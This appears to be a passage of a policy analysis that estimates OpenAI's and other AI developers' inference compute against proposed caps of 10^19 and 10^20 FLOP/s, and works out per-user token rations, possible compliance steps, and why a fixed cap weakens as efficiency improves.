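In February 2023, a little over two months after ChatGPT launched, Patel and Ahmad estimated in *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption*, written for SemiAnalysis, that OpenAI needed 28,936 A100s to serve it. The A100, Nvidia's main AI chip before the H100, is rated at about 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s at 16 bits, so those chips had a combined capacity of 9 × 10^18 FLOP/s, just under the lower cap of 10^19. At 8 bits, the precision that Patel and Ahmad assumed, their capacity was 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is above that cap.

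They estimated compute from usage, assuming that 13 million people a day each received 15 replies of 2,000 tokens from a model with 175 billion parameters, all of them active. That is 4.5 million tokens a second at 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP each, or about 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s of performed compute. The reply length looks high, since Epoch AI later used 500 tokens and called that generous. With 500-token replies, the performed compute falls to about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

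Patel and Ahmad also calculated that answering every Google search with the ChatGPT of that month would take 4.1 million A100s. Together, those chips have a rated capacity of 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or 13 times the higher cap. "This is never going to happen, of course," they wrote. Less than three years later, Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, each with roughly three times the capacity of an A100.

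Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's whole fleet, including the chips used for research, was equivalent to 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. The 2023 fleet had a rated capacity of almost exactly 10^20 FLOP/s, the limit Aguirre proposed. If the fleet grew steadily through 2025, it had about 500,000 H100-equivalents when he published his cap on 5 March, with a rated capacity five times the limit.

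The chips that served customers reached 10^20 FLOP/s later, around the end of 2024 on this estimate. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion of its $6.8 billion cloud bill on inference that year, or 26%. If inference used the same share of the chips, that was about 102,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's alternative estimate from cloud spending gives a larger fleet for that date, and would put the inference part at 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

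Other developers were in the same position. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had about 420,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and Anthropic had 209,000, although the DeepMind figure rests on a guess about how Google divides its chips. In late 2024 Meta built a single training cluster of 100,000 H100s, with a rated capacity of 9.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Aguirre described his plan as minimally invasive, which is hard to reconcile with a limit on rated capacity that several companies had already passed.

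### Projected fleets for 2026 and 2027

The figures here are projections from announced plans. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's fleet provided about 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s per megawatt at 16 bits. Nvidia's description of a data centre full of Rubin chips implies 1.6 × 10^18 per megawatt.

OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2026 can be roughly estimated in three ways. Epoch AI cites other analysts' forecasts that OpenAI will have 5 to 6 gigawatts, which is 4.5 to 5.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s at the 2025 rate per megawatt. OpenAI plans to triple its spending on compute in 2026, which gives 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s if a dollar buys the same capacity as before. Epoch AI itself expects OpenAI to have about four times as many H100-equivalents as in 2025, because newer chips do more per watt, which gives 6.9 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

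The main source for 2027 is OpenAI's memo to its investors. According to Quartz (2026), the company expects capacity in the "low-double-digit range" of gigawatts in 2027 and 30 gigawatts by 2030. Epoch AI interprets the 2027 figure as perhaps 12 gigawatts at the end of that year.

| Date | Basis | Rated capacity at 16 bits (FLOP/s) | Multiple of 10^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 28,936 A100s serving ChatGPT | 9.0 × 10^18 | 0.09 |
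| December 2023 | whole fleet, 103,000 H100-equivalents | 1.0 × 10^20 | 1 |
| December 2024 | whole fleet, 386,000 | 3.8 × 10^20 | 4 |
| December 2025 | whole fleet, 1.74 million | 1.7 × 10^21 | 17 |
| December 2026 (projection) | 5–6 gigawatts, or fourfold growth | 4.5–6.9 × 10^21 | 45–69 |
| December 2027 (projection) | 12 gigawatts | 1.1–1.9 × 10^22 | 110–190 |

If half of each projected fleet serves customers, as in 2025, the compute of the inference chips alone will be 22 to 34 times the higher cap at the end of 2026 and 55 to 95 times a year later.

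Companies often fall short of such plans. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, reports that OpenAI had identified just over 8 gigawatts of capacity when it wrote the memo. Futurism's *Bragging Rights* cites reporting that developers have delayed or cancelled roughly half of the data centres due to open in the United States. Even if OpenAI added only half the capacity it plans, it would have about 7 gigawatts at the end of 2027, more than 60 times the higher cap on rated capacity.

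OpenAI, a competitor, also told its investors that Anthropic would have 7 to 8 gigawatts by the end of 2027. Epoch AI cites forecasts for 2026 well above OpenAI's figure for that year. At Anthropic's 2025 computing capacity per megawatt, 7 to 8 gigawatts would provide 6.0 to 6.8 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

### Dividing the cap among the users

A cap on the total works like a ration. If OpenAI shared 10^20 FLOP/s of performed compute equally among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, each would get:

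10^20 FLOP/s × 86,400 seconds ÷ (1.2 × 10^9 users × 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token) = 36,000 tokens a day

If the cap counts rated capacity and the chips run at 10% utilisation, the ration is 3,600 tokens a day. The table shows the same calculation for the lower cap and for a small and a very large model.

| Active parameters | 10^20, performed | 10^20, rated | 10^19, performed | 10^19, rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
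| 15 billion | 240,000 | 24,000 | 24,000 | 2,400 |
| 100 billion | 36,000 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 360 |
| 500 billion | 7,200 | 720 | 720 | 72 |

The average ChatGPT user sends 3.7 messages a day, which comes to 3,700 tokens if each message uses 1,000, including hidden reasoning. A cap of 10^20 on performed compute would allow about ten times today's ordinary chat. A cap of 10^20 on rated capacity, or of 10^19 on performed compute, would allow almost exactly today's amount. The tightest limit, 10^19 on rated capacity, would allow each user 360 tokens a day, enough for one answer of about 270 words without reasoning, or about 54 words if the model has 500 billion active parameters.

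These rations are too generous because they leave out peak hours and API traffic. A cap that applies at every moment has to hold in the busiest hour, and if traffic then runs at 1.5 times the average, the ration of 36,000 tokens a day falls to 24,000. OpenAI's API traffic takes about 1.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s after the deduction for stored text, which would cut the 36,000 to 29,000 tokens a day for each ChatGPT user under a performed cap of 10^20. Under a rated cap at 10% utilisation, OpenAI could perform only 10^19 FLOP/s in all. Its API customers alone would need nearly twice that, leaving nothing for ChatGPT.

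Agents use up a ration much faster than chat does. A typical request from a coding agent takes 3,500 new tokens when the service has stored nine-tenths of the input, so a daily ration of 36,000 tokens covers ten requests and a daily ration of 3,600 covers one. If fixing a bug took 50 requests, it would use five days' ration under the looser limit and seven weeks' under the tighter one.

Professional use is heavier still. According to Epoch AI, Apple reportedly lets some of its software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. Epoch AI calculates that this would buy about 5 million written tokens a day at the price of Claude Opus 4.7, assuming that services have stored 80% of the input. Counting new input as well, an engineer who spent the full $300 would use 30 million tokens a day, the daily ration of more than 800 people. The average Meta employee uses about a tenth of that, 3.2 million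 new tokens a day.

Epoch AI puts the number of software engineers in the world at about 30 million and cites a 2025 survey in which 47% of developers used AI every day. If those 14 million people all used as much as Meta's average employee, they would need:

14.1 × 10^6 engineers × 3.2 × 10^6 tokens a day × 2 × 10^11 FLOP ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 10^20 FLOP/s

If everyone in one profession used agents at one company's current rate, they could use up the entire higher cap. Several developers would share this demand, each with its own allowance, but the calculation leaves out agents used by people in other professions.

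### What a company could lawfully do

What OpenAI would have to do to comply depends on whether the regulator limits the computation it performs or the rated capacity of its inference chips. The total computation it performs exceeds only the lower cap, but the rated capacity is several times the higher cap.

**Busier chips.** Raising utilisation would not help a service stay under a cap on performed compute, because the same answers take the same number of operations. Under a cap on rated capacity, it is the obvious first step. OpenAI could keep about 101,000 H100s for inference. To serve its present traffic, they would have to average 34% of their 16-bit rating, and 51% in the busiest hour, compared with roughly 13% in the busiest hour of October 2025.

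That is a large improvement but probably achievable. In Epoch AI's model, which is fitted to benchmarks, a Blackwell rack reaches 128% of its 16-bit rating because it calculates at 4 bits. A company under a 16-bit limit would therefore have a strong incentive to buy chips that run fast in low-precision formats. It could also retire old models that occupy chips without fully using them, and move work out of busy hours. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic already cuts quotas at peak times and rewards people for using Claude at other times.

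If the regulator rated chips at 4 bits, the limit would favour older hardware. A cap of 10^20 would then allow 139 GB200 racks or 93 of the newer GB300 racks. A rack of either kind moves 576 terabytes a second between memory and processors, so the older racks would have 1.5 times the total memory speed, which limits how fast a service can write replies.

**More stored text.** Storing nine-tenths of an agent's input cuts the tokens the chips must process from 26,000 to 3,500 per request. Computation falls by less, five- or sixfold instead of sevenfold for Kimi K2.6, because the model still attends to stored text. Most services already store text, so they have less left to save. If OpenAI's API customers went from 70% stored input to 90%, an average request, which reads 6,000 tokens and writes 800, would go from 2,600 new tokens to 1,400.

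Memory limits how many tokens a rack can store. A GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, and K2.6's parameters take up half a terabyte of it. The rest could hold about 370 million tokens, or the working text of some 15,000 agents at 25,000 tokens each. An agent that pauses for an hour while a program runs takes up its share of that memory the whole time, unless the operator moves its text to slower storage.

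**Smaller models.** Going from 100 billion active parameters to 15 billion cuts the computation per token nearly sevenfold, the largest reduction from any single response to a cap. Google launched its Bard chatbot in 2023 with a lightweight version of its LaMDA model, and Patel and Ahmad thought it did so to protect its profit margins. Aguirre noted in 2025 that the cost of inference was already pushing companies toward smaller models.

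Developers often improve a small model by distillation, which means training it on the output of a larger one. Under Aguirre's accounting rules, distillation helps a service stay under the rate limit but not the training limit, because the small model's total includes the computation used to train the large one. A company therefore could not comply by training a model above 10^27 FLOP, distilling it and serving only the small version.

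Recent price cuts give some idea of how fast efficiency is improving. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 costs 25% less than Fable 5 on typical workloads. Anthropic attributes both reductions to a mix of lower prices and better efficiency, so computation per task may have fallen by less.

**Limits on reasoning and agents.** By the central estimate, switching off hidden reasoning would halve the computation for chat, from 1.0 × 10^19 to 5.1 × 10^18 FLOP/s, but users would notice the worse answers. Quotas on agents would affect far fewer people. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) reported 1.6 million weekly Codex users in February, when ChatGPT had about 900 million. But the number of Codex users had more than tripled since the start of the year. Three more triplings would bring it to 43 million,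 and at a million new tokens a day each, that many users would use up the higher cap by themselves.

A cap on each company's total would give companies a reason to move work to other companies. Microsoft already runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. If that computation counts as Microsoft's, OpenAI could stay under the cap by sending developers there. It would currently lose money by doing so, because under an agreement made in April 2026 it no longer receives a share of Microsoft's revenue from those services. A regulator could prevent this kind of shift by counting the computation of all copies of a model together, whoever runs them.

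The next table shows how close OpenAI would get to the stricter limit of 10^19 FLOP/s on performed compute if it took these measures one after another at today's level of use.

| Step | OpenAI's performed compute (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|
| Today's central estimate | 3.4 × 10^19 |
| Send 70% of chat and API tokens to a model with 15 billion active parameters | 1.6 × 10^19 |
| Switch off hidden reasoning in chat | 1.4 × 10^19 |
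| Store 90% of API input instead of 70% | 1.1 × 10^19 |
| Halve the quotas of Codex users | 8.5 × 10^18 |

OpenAI would need all four steps to comply, and even then only its daily average would be under the cap. The busiest hour, at 1.5 times the average, would still reach 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The first step accounts for most of the reduction, but it may save less than it appears to, since OpenAI probably sends many requests to small models already. That step alone would be enough to meet the higher cap on rated capacity, because hardware at that cap could handle the remaining 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s at 16% utilisation on average and 24% at the peak.

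### Growth uses up the savings

Each of these steps reduces computation only once, while use keeps growing. If OpenAI's traffic grew tenfold a year, as Google's has, with models of the same size, its performed compute would go from 3.4 × 10^19 to 10^20 FLOP/s in under six months. Together, the four steps in the table cut computation by a factor of four, which would delay reaching 10^20 FLOP/s by about seven months.

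Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given performance every year. Aguirre cites a 2.5-fold yearly reduction for image recognition. If chatbots improved at that rate and traffic still grew tenfold a year, OpenAI's performed compute would grow fourfold a year and pass 10^20 in about nine months.

The company would also have good reason to use the computation it saved. Epoch AI points out that cheaper tokens create new uses while they reduce the cost of old ones. ChatGPT's history fits this. Patel and Ahmad's model of early 2023 used 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token, nearly twice the central value for late 2026. Yet ChatGPT and Codex together now perform about nine times as much computation as Patel and Ahmad's figures imply for ChatGPT in early 2023.

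Some improvements that make replies cheaper don't help a company comply with a cap on operations performed. Speculative decoding, for example, slightly increases the number of operations, so it would bring the company closer to the limit. Under a cap on the rated capacity of its hardware, speculative decoding would be among the best measures available.

### Why a fixed cap loosens

Falling computation per answer makes it easier for a service to comply, and it also lets a service at the limit do more. If the 2.5-fold yearly gain held, the ration of 36,000 tokens a day would be equivalent to 90,000 of today's tokens after one year and 225,000 after two. In the fourth year it would pass a million, about what an active coding agent uses in a day. Each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users could then keep such an agent running, at today's quality, without the service using more operations per second.

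Such gains would also expand the use that Aguirre fears. After five years of them, a company under a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s could run about 1.4 billion sessions of today's quality instead of 14 million, and could assign them to one project.

Cheaper hardware also weakens the limit. Aguirre cites evidence that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 30% a year. At that rate, chips that cost about $3 billion today would cost about $500 million in five years, so many more organisations could afford to run at the limit. He also expects that fewer and fewer chips will be needed to reach any fixed threshold, until a single processor is enough, and says that this will make the caps harder to maintain.

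Because algorithms improve, Aguirre would let an international agency lower the limit. If algorithms became 2.5 times as efficient each year, the agency would have to cut the limit by 60% annually to offset the gain, from 10^20 to 4 × 10^19 after one year, 1.6 × 10^19 after two and 10^18 after five.

A mass service could maintain its current level of use only if its own models improved as fast as the limit fell. Even then, its users would never get more than the equivalent of today's 36,000 tokens a day each. Longer tasks would have to fit within that amount, and a service at the limit could add users only by giving each person less. By holding capability constant, which is the purpose of the cap, the agency would also hold constant the amount of ordinary chat, translation and coding help that one company could supply.

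The agency would also need to know how fast models were improving, and the evidence for language models is imprecise. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, gives Kimi K2.6 a score of 152, close to what GPT-5 achieved eight months earlier. K2.6 has 32 billion active parameters, while Epoch AI's guess for GPT-5 was 50 to 300 billion, so the computation per token for that level of performance fell by a factor between 1.6 and 9. An agency that believed the lower figure would have cut the limit from 10^20 to 6.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s over those eight months, and OpenAI would still be under it. If it believed the higher figure, the limit would be 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and OpenAI would be using three times that much.
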